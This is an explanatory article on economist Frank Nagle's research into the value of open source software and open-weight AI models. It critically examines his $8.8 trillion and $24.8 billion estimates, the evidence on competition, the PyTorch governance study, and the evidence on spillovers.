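# Frank Nagle on the economics and policy of open-weight AI models

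## Who is Frank Nagle, and how does he put a value on free software?

Frank Nagle is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies software and artificial intelligence (AI) models that people can use without buying a licence. Much of his recent work concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its output. Nagle argues that open-weight models create much economic value, that the United States may gain from investing in them, and that companies use them too little. He put the forgone savings at about $25 billion in an interview with George Washington University's open source office, GW OSPO's *Frank Nagle* (2025). His reasoning about AI grew out of his earlier work on ordinary free software, which is best known for an estimate that open source software is worth $8.8 trillion.

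### Career and funders

Nagle worked in computer security before he became an economist. The CV he posted at MIT (Nagle, 2025) lists jobs from 2003 to 2011 at the vulnerability research firm iDefense, at Deloitte and at the security consultancy Mandiant. At Mandiant he also developed and taught a course that the FBI required for its new cyber agents. He then took a doctorate at Harvard Business School, with a dissertation on whether freely shared digital goods help economies grow, and taught at the University of Southern California and, from 2018 to 2025, at Harvard. In an early paper on the free web server Apache, he and the economist Shane Greenstein called this kind of software "digital dark matter" because it contributes a lot to the economy but hardly appears in the statistics.

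Nagle moved to MIT in 2025. That May, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts and promotes open source projects, made him its advising chief economist. The job is partly advocacy. In the Linux Foundation's announcement (2025), he described his focus as "expanding the open source market position through partnerships, research and advocacy", particularly in AI.

He has since also joined Microsoft. In July 2026 the IWB Blog, which covers technology and business, called him the newly appointed chief economist of the company's AI Economy Institute. Microsoft confirms the appointment but gives his title as Chief AI Economist and doesn't give a start date. It says he is still a research scientist at MIT. It is unclear whether he still works for the Linux Foundation, because Microsoft's biography omits that post, while the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Frank Nagle* page lists it and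 omits Microsoft.

Several of these organisations have a stake in his conclusions. According to his CV, the Linux Foundation gave Nagle and his Harvard colleague Karim Lakhani four grants worth about $1.66 million between 2018 and 2024, and the code-hosting company GitHub, which Microsoft owns, gave him another $300,000. The Linux Foundation also sponsored the $8.8 trillion study. Meta, which develops the Llama models, says in *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) that it commissioned the foundation's 2025 report on the economic effects of open source AI. Nagle presented the report's findings on the foundation's website and disclosed the commission in his second sentence. His newest employer, Microsoft, says in *AI Economy Institute* (2025) that the institute's research informs the company's strategy and public policy work. Microsoft sells access to both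 closed and open models, so its interest in the question is probably less one-sided than the Linux Foundation's.

None of this makes his numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check which assumptions are stated with the headline figure and which appear only in the appendix.

### What "open" means for an AI model

Open source software has code that anyone may read, change and pass on. An AI model has more parts than its code. In an interview with Krass (2025) in *Q&A*, Nagle called the code "just the first step" and listed the others: the training data, the resulting weights, and the underlying computing power.

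In the strict sense, an open source AI model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its data for an outsider to rebuild it. An open-weight model only has to include its weights. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and everyone else pays to send it requests.

Nagle uses the term "open source AI" more broadly than its strict sense allows. In TFiR's *Frank Nagle on the Economics of Open Source AI* in July 2025, he said he takes a "big tent" view, in which "open sourcing even a part of it, that's better than keeping everything closed". Some in the open source movement disagree. After the Meta-commissioned report came out, Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, objected that the Llama models do not qualify as open source and that neither Meta nor the report acknowledged this. Other critics quoted in ITPro's *Meta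 faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* thought the report amounted to marketing for Llama.

The broad definition of open source is reasonable for an economist who is counting savings, because a firm that wants to run a model cheaply on its own machines needs the weights and can usually do without the training data. But people also value open source because outsiders can inspect it, and releasing the weights doesn't guarantee that benefit. Nagle told Krass that unless an AI is fully open, it will be hard to understand how it makes decisions, which bears on fairness, bias and other safety concerns. The broad definition therefore supports his argument about cost much better than it would support an argument about transparency.

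### A price of zero and an unknown quantity

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be shut out. Open source software fits this definition well, as a firm that copies a free library takes nothing from the next firm. A model's published weights are also a public good, but the computing time needed to run them is not, because a chip busy with one customer's request cannot serve another's.

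Public goods tend to attract too little money, since each user can wait for somebody else to pay. They are also hard to measure, and Nagle focuses on this problem. He told GW OSPO that his interest began before his academic career, when an executive approved the release of some internal tools as open source without any economic analysis. Economists value things by multiplying price by quantity. Open source usually has a price of zero, and its quantity is unknown because people copy the code without telling anyone. The calculated value is therefore usually zero, and national statistics record almost nothing. Economists in the US government had already met this problem. Santiago Calderón, Guci and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub* that no standard method satisfactorily measures the scope and impact of open source.

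Earlier attempts to value free software had each solved part of the problem. Villa (2024), in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, a post on the software company Tidelift's blog, traces them back to a tool that estimated programming costs from the size of a codebase. The tool put the cost of replicating Debian, a free operating system, at one to two billion dollars as of 2000, but nobody knew how many people used Debian. A later study for the European Commission estimated that open source adds €65 to €95 billion to the European Union's GDP. Nagle sat on that study's board of experts. No estimate had yet combined the cost of the code with a worldwide count of its users.

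### The $8.8 trillion study

Manuel Hoffmann, Nagle and Yanuo Zhou put a value on free software in a Harvard working paper from January 2024, *The Value of Open Source Software*. The Decoder's *Study* describes their two sources of usage data: a census of the open source code inside companies' products, and BuiltWith, a dataset that identifies the code running on companies' public websites. BuiltWith covers nearly nine million sites, according to The Stack. For each package, the researchers counted the lines of code and used COCOMO II, a standard software engineering formula, to estimate how many hours a programmer would need to write it from scratch. They then converted the hours into a labour cost.

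They then added up the costs in two ways. Writing every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own version of each package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion.

An invented example shows how the same code can yield such different totals. Suppose the world has only two free packages. One handles dates; it would cost $10,000 to write, and 2,000 firms use it. The other plans shipping routes; it would cost $90,000 to write, and ten firms use it. Writing each package once costs $100,000. If each firm has to write its own copy, the date package costs 2,000 × $10,000, or $20 million, and the shipping package costs 10 × $90,000, or $900,000. The total is then $20.9 million, 209 times the first figure.

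If package *i* costs *cᵢ* to write and has *nᵢ* users, the first total is the sum of *cᵢ* and the second is the sum of *cᵢ* × *nᵢ*. The second divided by the first is the average number of users per package, weighted by cost. In the real study this ratio is about 2,100, so the $8.8 trillion mostly measures how many firms rely on the same code. The study also found that 5 percent of the developers, about 3,000 people, account for 96 percent of that total. The Decoder relays the researchers' warning of a "tragedy of the commons", in which people overuse a shared resource and underfund it. Copying does not wear software out, so the scarce resource is presumably those developers' time.

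The third headline claim is that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software without open source. Whitacre (2024) explains the calculation in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, and adding $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion, roughly 3.5 times the actual figure. “3.5 times as much” would be more accurate, since the increase is about 2.6 times current spending. The calculation also adds a one-off cost to an annual one. A firm that rewrote its date package would have to maintain it, but would not have to write it again the following year.

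### Would every firm really rebuild the code?

The larger problem is the assumption that each firm would do the work alone. Chad Whitacre, who at the time ran the open source programme at the software company Sentry and is no opponent of open source, pointed out that a company can build software, buy it or borrow it, and that using open source is borrowing. If open source vanished, most firms would surely buy. In a forum post, Whitacre gave the example of curl, a small free tool for moving data across networks. It is hard to imagine tens of thousands of companies each writing their own curl when one company could write it and sell it to the rest.

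Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou considered this case in an appendix. If a single firm recreates each package and charges for it, they value open source at $177 million, about 50,000 times less than the headline figure. Software spending would then rise by a factor of 1.00005, and Whitacre concluded that companies would spend almost nothing more. The researchers explained that they put more weight on the labour-cost method because the vendor case required many assumptions for which they lacked data. The difficulty is real, since nobody can observe the price of a product that has never been for sale. But the labour-cost case is not necessarily more realistic just because it is easier to calculate.

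The $177 million can't be the cost of replacing everything either, because writing the code just once would cost $4.15 billion, and no vendor would spend that much to earn so little. To get all the same software back, firms would have to pay at least $4.15 billion between them. How much more would depend on the vendors' power over prices. Gaynor, in *Putting a Price Tag on Open Source*, argues that competition is the factor people most often forget here, because a very profitable library would attract rivals and its price would fall. The table compares the possibilities with the $3.4 trillion that companies spent on software in 2020. Its third row is a hypothetical case in which vendors charge each customer 1 percent of what it would cost that customer to build the code.

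| If open source vanished and ... | Firms would pay | Increase over 2020 software spending |
|---|---|---|
| vendors sold replacements, as in the study's appendix | $177 million | 0.005% |
| vendors only recovered the cost of writing the code once | $4.15 billion | 0.12% |
| vendors charged each user 1% of its own rebuilding cost | $88 billion | 2.6% |
| every firm rebuilt all the code it uses | $8.8 trillion | 259% |

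The last row looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate, because a firm would rebuild a package only if that were cheaper than buying a substitute or going without. Many of the 2,000 users of the hypothetical date package would not pay $10,000 for it.

Villa, however, considers the total too low, because the study leaves out operating systems and seems to miss web browsers too. He is right that the count of code is incomplete, but operating systems are also the clearest case of what Whitacre describes, since Microsoft built Windows and sold it to everyone. A stronger point in the study's favour is that replacement cost leaves out lost time. Ann Schlemmer, the chief executive of the database company Percona, told The Stack that without open source, developers would have been stuck reinventing the wheel instead of making something new. The products they would never have got round to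 making are part of the value of free software, and none of the rows above includes them.

In his own summary of the study, which Whitacre quotes, Nagle said that $8.8 trillion is the cost if each company had to rewrite every package it uses. Later accounts have tended to omit that condition. Nagle (2025), in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, repeated the "3.5 times" claim without it. The same month, SiliconANGLE's *Research shows open source fuels economic growth, AI innovation* (2025), an account of an interview that the Linux Foundation sponsored, described the total as time saved plus the profits of companies that use open source, although the study's method doesn't involve profits.

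The method is hard to apply to AI. Training is the main cost of a model, so counting lines of code reveals little about it. Nagle told SiliconANGLE that valuing open source AI would mean measuring more things, including data, models and how companies use them. He told TFiR that much of the evidence is in private company records. But open-weight models are easier to study than free software in one respect, because running them takes computing power, which companies sell by the unit, so there is a price above zero and a recorded quantity.

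## How much could users save by switching to open models?

Nagle and Daniel Yue, an assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, analysed prices and quantities recorded on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), they estimated that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models whenever a cheaper open model scored better. The working paper is dated 18 November 2025, and there seems to be no later version. The percentage behind the estimate follows fairly directly from their data, but the dollar total depends on an estimate of market size that is probably at least double the true figure.

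### What developers buy on OpenRouter

Nagle and Yue collected each model's daily usage and prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. OpenRouter handles roughly 1 percent of the market they study, where developers pay by the token to use models in their own software. That market excludes chatbot subscriptions, image and video generation, models customers have retrained for their own purposes, and open models that firms run on their own machines. For each model, they used the lowest price any inference provider charged. They added test scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs standard benchmarks, and from LM Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers.

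Closed models took about 80 percent of the tokens and 96 percent of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.70 million, while those of DeepSeek, the top earner among developers of open models, brought in $76,000. Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, which is 87 percent less. (Nagle and Yue also say that closed models cost six times as much. That ratio comes from a slightly different average; these two prices give a ratio of eight.)

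The price gap is well supported. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied the same platform separately in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* and found that open models cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed models with the same test scores. The usage shares are less certain. Demirer and colleagues chart open models' share peaking at 45 percent in August 2025, but write in their introduction that it stayed below 30 percent. Nagle and Yue report a range of 15 to 30 percent.

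On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, the open models in use scored about 90 percent as high as the closed ones. This can understate the difference. If a closed model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and an open one answers 72, the open model scores 90 percent as high but makes 40 percent more mistakes.

Open models have also been catching up faster. For each week, Nagle and Yue took the closed model with the highest score and counted the weeks until an open model matched it. The average wait on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. TFiR's *Why Open Models Hold Trillions in Future Value* quotes Nagle as saying that open models catch up "within three or four weeks", which contradicts his paper, though he may have meant months.

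Even 13 weeks probably understates the time from a closed model's release until an open model matches it, because Nagle and Yue restart the count every week. If a closed model leads for 26 weeks before an open one matches it, they count waits of 26, 25, 24 and so on down to 1, which average 13.5. Other estimates of the lag are longer. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025), which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, put open models nine to 12 months behind in mid-2025. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST judged DeepSeek V4, an open model, to be about as capable as a closed model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own test results suggested a lag of about two months, but NIST included tests that are not public.

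Nagle and Yue also checked whether price and test scores could explain the low use of open models. They ran a regression on data from July 2025:

log(tokens) = *a* + *b* × log(price) + *c* × (test scores) + *d* × (open or closed) + error

Here *d* measures how much less use an open model gets than a closed model with the same price and scores. Their estimates of *d* run from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since e^−1.0 is 0.37 and e^−2.1 is 0.12, open models got 63 to 88 percent less use than comparable closed ones. The estimate stays negative but loses statistical significance when they let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models. They present the result as a correlation, because reputation, reliability and other unobserved factors also affect usage.

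### The simulation

To turn this pattern into dollars, Nagle and Yue simulated a switch, using 14 weeks of data from June to August 2025. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take one closed model in one week, with its price and its score on one test.
2. Look for open models available that week that cost less and score higher.
3. If several qualify, choose one by a fixed rule: the highest score, the lowest price, or the best ratio of performance to price.
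4. Move all of the closed model's usage to the chosen open model, and multiply the tokens by the difference in price.
5. If no open model qualifies, leave the usage where it is. Then add up the savings over all models and weeks.

One of their examples compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which costs $2.00 per million prompt tokens (the text a user sends in), with Qwen 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which costs $0.18. Qwen scored higher on GPQA, 75 percent to 67, and on the coding test LiveCodeBench, 52 percent to 46. A developer who sends a billion prompt tokens pays $2,000 for GPT-4.1 and $180 for Qwen, so switching saves $1,820, or 91 percent.

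On OpenRouter, 92 percent of closed models had an open alternative that was better and cheaper by this standard. Those closed models accounted for 79 percent of closed-model tokens. Depending on the test and the rule, switching would have cut total spending by 57.4 to 80.0 percent, with a median of 70.6 percent. Over a full year, the savings would have been $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter alone.

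The result depends heavily on what "better" means. The simulation compares models on one test at a time and then averages the results, so an open model doesn't have to be better on all four tests. In the GPQA run, a programmer's requests go to whichever open model is better at science questions. Demirer and colleagues found that programming accounts for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent usage, but the coding test, LiveCodeBench, isn't a close match for that work either. It consists of problems from programming competitions, and Nagle and Yue themselves distinguish it from tests that use real software projects.

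The simulation also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for the same job. A model that is cheap per token can still be expensive per task if it writes much more. When NIST compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on cost, DeepSeek was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks, a much less uniform advantage than the token prices suggest. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance. List prices may also overstate what developers pay, since many providers discount text that a customer sends repeatedly, and Demirer and colleagues could not observe those discounts in OpenRouter's usage data.

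### From 1 percent of the market to all of it

Nagle and Yue then applied the savings rate to the whole market. Their preferred estimate is $24.8 billion a year, or 70.6 percent of a $35.1 billion market. Their estimates range from $20.1 billion, with the lowest savings rate, to $48.3 billion, with the highest rate and a market size that they inferred from OpenAI's revenue.

Nagle and Yue extrapolated the $35.1 billion for 2025 from Menlo Ventures' estimate that spending on model access rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. They treated the first number as spending in 2024 and the second as spending in the first six months of 2025, and fitted an exponential curve through them. On that curve, the rate of spending grows tenfold in a year, and spending in the second half of 2025 comes to $26.7 billion. In an appendix, they report that a straight line gives $21.2 billion for the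 year and a power law gives $24.9 billion. They call the exponential version conservative because their other two methods, which start from Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, give larger estimates of the market.

Menlo's later figures don't fit the curve. In December, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in the firm's year-end report that companies spent $12.5 billion on model access over the whole year. If companies had already spent $8.4 billion by June, they would have spent only $4.1 billion in the second half of a booming year. The $8.4 billion seems much more likely to have been an annual rate. The December figure is narrower because it leaves out models that cloud companies serve. But the same exclusion lowered Menlo's estimate of all generative AI spending in 2024 by only $2.3 billion, so the excluded part would have had to grow about tenfold to explain the difference.

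Nagle and Yue also applied their method inconsistently. For the Google and OpenAI estimates, they calculated OpenRouter's share of the total and used it to scale up OpenRouter's annual revenue of $182 million. They calculated a share of 1.06 percent for the Menlo figure too, but didn't scale up from it. Doing so gives a market of about $17.2 billion. The table applies their median savings rate of 70.6 percent to each possible market size.

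| Basis for the size of the 2025 market | Market | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $60.4 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Google's token counts | $42.7 billion | $30.2 billion |
| Menlo's mid-year figure, exponential curve (preferred) | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Menlo's mid-year figure, power law | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Menlo's mid-year figure, straight line | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
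| Menlo's mid-year figure, scaled by OpenRouter's share | $17.2 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Year-end count by Tully and colleagues | $12.5 billion | $8.8 billion |

For 2025, savings of about $10 billion seem easier to defend than $24.8 billion. Nagle and Yue describe their market sizes as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the lower figure is consistent with that, but most people who repeat the $24.8 billion figure don't mention how rough it is.

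Every row also assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble everyone else's. Nagle and Yue call this "a very strong assumption" and argue that it makes their estimate too low, because people who choose a marketplace with many models should be unusually willing to try open ones. Menlo's surveys support them on usage, putting open models at 13 percent of workloads in mid-2025 and 11 percent of the enterprise market by the end of the year. But other firms may not be able to save the same percentage. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as disproportionately start-ups, and a large company with contracts and audited systems would probably find switching harder. The 2025 usage pattern also doesn't carry over to 2026. Tunguz (2026) counted 69 percent of OpenRouter's tokens going to open models in one week, although *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (Axios,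 2026) reported that the price gap persisted.

### How much of the saving needs open models?

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users of open models would pay if those models vanished and each user moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending across the market would rise by only 1.0 to 3.5 percent, or $350 million to $1.23 billion. This is their estimate of the value that open models already provide to users through lower prices, and it is at most one-twentieth of the $24.8 billion.

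The increase would be small partly because open models had so little of the market, but also because some closed models were cheap. Open models earned about 4.2 percent of OpenRouter's revenue, so an increase of 1.0 to 3.5 percent of total revenue would raise their users' bills by roughly 24 to 84 percent if they switched to closed models. The average closed model cost about eight times as much as the average open one, but the cheapest adequate closed model apparently cost less than twice as much.

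Many users of expensive closed models could therefore save most of the money without leaving closed models at all. Suppose a closed model as good as Qwen 235B cost 84 percent more than Qwen, or about $0.33 per million tokens. The developer who pays $2,000 for GPT-4.1 would then pay $330, and would get $1,670 of the $1,820 saving. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that switching to newer closed models would remove some of the inefficiency, and mention Google's Gemini Flash Lite series as an example of cheap closed models. They don't estimate how much. Without that number, the $24.8 billion measures the cost of using outdated or overpriced models, and only an unknown part of it is specific to openness. (Cheap open models may be one reason that cheap closed ones exist, in which case openness deserves some indirect credit.)

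### Why buyers stay with closed models

Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations and say that their data can't separate them. Some are preferences that a well-informed buyer could reasonably have:

- Switching is costly. Teams adapt their prompts and workflows to the quirks of one model and have to redo that work if they leave. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, that these costs are a valid concern; the $25 billion doesn't account for them.
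- A large provider accepts some liability. Nagle wrote in a blog post, which ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* quotes, that closed providers can offer "contractual assurances" that open alternatives can't.
- Benchmarks miss some kinds of quality, such as safety, style and how often a model makes things up.
- Some buyers worry about security, or want to keep access to several families of models.

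Other explanations are failures of information. Buyers may not know that a better model has come out, or may pick a famous brand because nobody will blame them for it. Some believe that using an open model exposes their private data to competitors or the public. Nagle told Eastwood that this is wrong, because a company can run an open model on its own servers. Others confuse where a model was trained with where it is hosted. In ITPro's article, a security executive compared using DeepSeek to "printing out and handing over your confidential information". That worry is fair if the data goes to a service in China, but not if the same weights run on a machine in the United States.

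Nagle is right about the misconception, but his savings estimate may not hold for a firm that keeps everything on its own servers. The $0.23 average is the price of open models hosted by outside companies, which receive their customers' data. A firm that uses its own servers has to buy and run the hardware, which could cost more or less than $0.23 per million tokens depending on how heavily the firm uses it.

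The available evidence suggests that software developers, at least, stay with closed models more out of preference than ignorance. Menlo Ventures found that 66 percent of the teams it surveyed had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider within the past year, while only 11 percent had changed provider. It concluded that teams choose models for performance rather than price. Demirer and colleagues observed that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its users came almost one for one from the previous version, with little effect on competing models. Developers who upgrade that quickly probably know about new releases. They may stay with one company because of switching costs or because its models are better in ways that aren't measured. In *What comes next with open models* (2026), the AI newsletter Interconnects said that many of the closed models' most impressive gains over open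 ones "feel totally unmeasured on public benchmarks".

Whether the headline figure represents a real gain to users depends on why they pay more for closed models. A buyer who knows about Qwen and still pays $1,820 more for GPT-4.1 must think that its unmeasured advantages are worth at least that much, and would be worse off after switching. A buyer who pays more because they wrongly believe that Qwen leaks private data would be better off switching. Nagle and Yue write that low use of open models "need not imply irrational consumer behavior", and they describe their estimate as the implicit value that buyers place on factors the data don't show. Nagle has gone further in interviews, telling Eastwood that most organisations don't need to pay six times as much for a small improvement in performance. He could be right, but the paper doesn't show it, and nobody seems to have measured how much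 of the spending comes from mistakes.

### Savings for buyers and gains for society

Society gains less than the buyer does, even when the buyer's saving is real, because much of that saving is income that a seller loses. Suppose OpenAI spends $400 (an invented figure) to process the billion tokens for which it charges $2,000, and Qwen's host charges exactly what its computing costs, $180. After the switch, the buyer is $1,820 better off and OpenAI has lost $1,600 in profit. Society gains the $220 difference between the two computing costs, minus whatever the switch itself cost.

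Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap between open and closed models mainly to competition rather than to a technological advantage in running them. This implies that most of the gap is the closed companies' margin, and that a large part of users' savings would be a transfer from those companies. Some of that margin pays for training, so it isn't simply waste. Lower prices would also lead people to use AI for things that aren't worth paying for now. That extra use would be a social gain, but the simulation leaves it out because it holds the number of tokens fixed.

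Nagle and Yue say their idea of "consumer savings" was only inspired by formal welfare analysis. They count only the direct savings from using open models, not what other developers learn from published models or what firms build by adapting them. They think those benefits could be larger than the savings they measured.

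## Does openness spread the gains from AI and keep the market competitive?

Nagle argues that open models not only save individual buyers money but also hold prices down across the market, because no single company decides who may run them. He also argues that they let outsiders learn from a model, adapt it and start businesses with it. Economists use the term "spillovers" for benefits that reach people who took no part in a transaction. Nagle's evidence on competition comes from AI models, but nearly all his evidence on spillovers comes from ordinary open source software.

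### Competition between hosts

A closed model's developer sets its price, whereas a company that hosts an open model can expect a rival to undercut it if it charges far more than its costs. Nagle and Yue give examples from OpenRouter, where sixteen inference providers offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model, and competed on price, speed and quality of service. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. OpenRouter listed five providers for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, Amazon and three regional versions of Google's service), but all five charged the same price, presumably set by Anthropic, so having several sellers didn't make the model cheaper for buyers.

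Nagle and Yue then compared each model's lowest price on OpenRouter in September 2025 with the number of companies hosting it. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23. This is negative, as their theory predicts, but weak. Its square is about 0.05, so the number of hosts accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in log prices. Among closed models, the correlation was slightly positive.

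The weak correlation doesn't show that extra hosts lower prices. Small models are cheap to run and more companies have the hardware for them, so small size could explain both the low prices and the extra hosts. The pattern could also be purely statistical, because the lowest of 16 prices will usually be below the lowest of two, even if the hosts ignore each other. If every host picked a price at random between $0.20 and $0.40, the lowest price would average $0.30 with one host and about $0.21 with 16. On the other hand, a model with a high profit margin should attract more hosts, which would hide some of the effect of competition. Following one model's price as hosts joined and left would be a better test.

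The case for the mechanism rests more on the size of the price gap between open and closed models than on this correlation. That gap is much larger than the differences between hosts' prices for the same open model. But Nagle and Yue have no data on what closed models cost to run, so they can't say exactly how much of the gap is profit. They also think cheap open models hold down the prices of closed ones. This is plausible, but they can't rule out other explanations, such as predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out rivals). OpenRouter may also be unusually competitive, because by default it considers price when dividing requests between a model's hosts.

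### Where market power can survive

Nagle and Yue cite *Old Moats for New Models*, in which Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj doubt that open models are enough to keep the industry competitive. Besides a model, a company that sells AI needs computing power, data and a way to reach customers. If a few firms control those things, they can keep their market power even when the model is free.

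Competition between hosts lowers prices in one layer of the industry, but the profits may move to another. That would be compatible with everything Nagle and Yue observed. Sixteen hosts of DeepSeek-V3 can compete away one another's margins while all of them pay a high price for chips. A company whose software most office workers already use can offer them its own model, regardless of what a slightly better open model costs elsewhere.

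Licences can also limit how much openness helps competition. Meta's Llama licence restricts users above a certain commercial scale, as ITPro noted in its report on the "open washing" dispute. Such terms probably most affect the companies best placed to challenge Meta.

### What happened when Meta gave up PyTorch

PyTorch is a free software framework that developers use to build and train AI models. Meta created it and controlled it until September 2022, when it handed the project to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, with a governing board that included Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The code was open source before and after, so only control changed. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) uses the handover to study whether other companies contribute more to an open project when its creator no longer runs it.

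They expected chip makers to behave differently from other firms. A chip maker has to spend money making PyTorch work well on its chips, and Meta could later have dropped support for those chips. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which a firm invests too little because somebody else could make the investment worthless. Companies that only use PyTorch in their products had less to fear.

Yue and Nagle collected the contributions of 4,138 people from April 2020 to September 2023 and identified their employers from email addresses and online profiles. They compared employees of outside companies with contributors who had no known company affiliation, before and after the transition. A contributor from an outside company had an 11.2 percent chance of contributing in a given month before the transition and a 15.0 percent chance after it. Yue and Nagle report this as a 25.7 percent increase,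 but they divide the increase by the later figure. Measured from the earlier figure, the rise is about 35 percent.

That overall result, an estimated gain of 3.1 percentage points relative to the unaffiliated contributors, is not statistically significant (the standard error is 2.0). The result is much firmer for chip makers, whose employees' monthly chance of contributing roughly doubled, from 9.9 to 20.2 percent (the paper's figure of 47.1 percent again comes from an odd calculation). Application developers and cloud companies did not contribute more. ChatGPT came out two months after the handover, so Yue and Nagle also checked whether the AI boom could explain the result, using contributors to Google's rival framework TensorFlow as a comparison. The chip makers' increase was specific to PyTorch.

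Meta's participation rose during the transition and then dropped sharply. Its staff made more than 70 percent of the code changes over the whole period, and the project's net increase in participation was very small. In his summary of the study for the Linux Foundation, Nagle mentioned only the "notable increase in corporate contributions". The foundation, which had taken over PyTorch, also funds his lab, although according to the paper it had no role in the analysis.

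The net effect was small, but the change in who contributed may matter for competition. Almost all of Google's contributions, for example, went into making PyTorch run efficiently on Google's own AI chips. If developers can move their work between chips more easily, chip suppliers have less power over them. Control of computing power is one of the bottlenecks that worry Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj.

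The study's findings are less encouraging for open-weight models. Chip makers held back even though PyTorch was already open, so free access was not enough to reassure them. One company usually trains an open-weight model and decides alone what the next version will be, much as Meta did with PyTorch before 2022. A firm that builds on such a model can keep the version it has but has no say in the next one.

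### Which firms and countries gain from free software

Nagle's earlier work suggests that firms get more out of free software if they help write it. In *Learning by Contributing*, he combined data on companies' technology use with records of who contributed code to Linux, the free operating system. Contributing firms captured up to 100 percent more value from open source than similar firms that used it without contributing. He favors the explanation that employees learn from experienced outsiders' comments on the code they submit. This fits his report in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods* that the benefit came mainly from writing code rather than from approving other people's.

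"Up to 100 percent" is the top of a range, and it refers to the value a firm gets from open source, not its overall productivity. If a firm that uses free software without contributing gains $1 million a year from it, a comparable contributor would gain at most $2 million. An alternative explanation for the difference is that firms with good programmers are more likely both to contribute and to use the software well. Nagle matched similar firms and followed them over time to reduce this problem, but matching can only account for differences recorded in the data.

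Using free software helps some firms much more than others. Nagle wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review that his study of more than 1,500 US companies from 2000 to 2009 found immediate productivity gains among heavy users and producers of information technology. Other companies gained nothing in the year they adopted it and only slightly afterward. *Crowdsourced digital goods and firm productivity* likewise found a positive return for firms with an "ecosystem of complementary capabilities" and none for firms without one. Smaller companies benefited more than large ones, perhaps because capital was scarcer for them. So free software seems to have narrowed the gap between small and large firms, but not between firms with and without technical skills.

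The evidence on countries is similar. Nagle and Greenstein (2020), in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, compared GitHub contributions with the founding of new companies around the world. They estimated that a 1 percent increase in contributions from a country's residents leads to 0.1 to 0.5 percent more technology start-ups there. In a country that produces 200 such start-ups a year, 10 percent more contributions would mean roughly two to ten more. They also found a 0.6 percent increase in the number of financing deals.

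More start-ups could themselves cause more open source activity, since start-ups employ programmers. In the published version, Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023) addressed this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in open source activity with causes unrelated to entrepreneurship. They conclude that they "cannot reject a causal interpretation", which is weaker than demonstrating one. They also found that open source adds to a country's existing strengths rather than substituting for them, and that it requires a skilled population. Countries that lack programmers are therefore the least likely to benefit, though they presumably most need help catching up.

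It's unclear how far these findings apply to AI models. The GitHub and Linux studies measure the effects of contributing, but a company that downloads a model's weights usually contributes nothing back. It may learn something by adapting the model, though it doesn't get comments from the people who trained it. But AI might require less expertise than free software did, because people can instruct a model in ordinary language. In that case, the gains could reach more firms than Nagle's older results suggest.

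### What is known about open AI models

Nagle's example of a spillover from AI itself is Nigerian teams adapting a model to African languages. A company that sells a closed model may see little profit in a language with few paying customers, but local developers who have a model's weights can retrain it themselves. The example doesn't show how often this happens or how much it is worth, and such retraining again depends on having skilled people locally.

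The Linux Foundation report that Meta commissioned in 2025 has broader figures, mostly from existing research. In Nagle's summary, about 63 percent of companies actively use open models, and 89 percent of organisations that have adopted AI use open source AI somewhere in their infrastructure. Two-thirds of organisations say open source AI is cheaper to deploy than proprietary AI, and nearly half give cost as a main reason for choosing it. Small businesses adopt it at higher rates than large ones.

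These numbers measure how many organisations use open AI at all, not how much they use it. A bank that transcribes its meetings with one open model and sends everything else to OpenAI counts towards the 89 percent. The figure can therefore be true even though Menlo Ventures put open models at only 13 percent of companies' AI workloads in the same year. The cost findings are based on opinions rather than financial accounts, and they don't show what the same firms would have paid for a cheap closed model.

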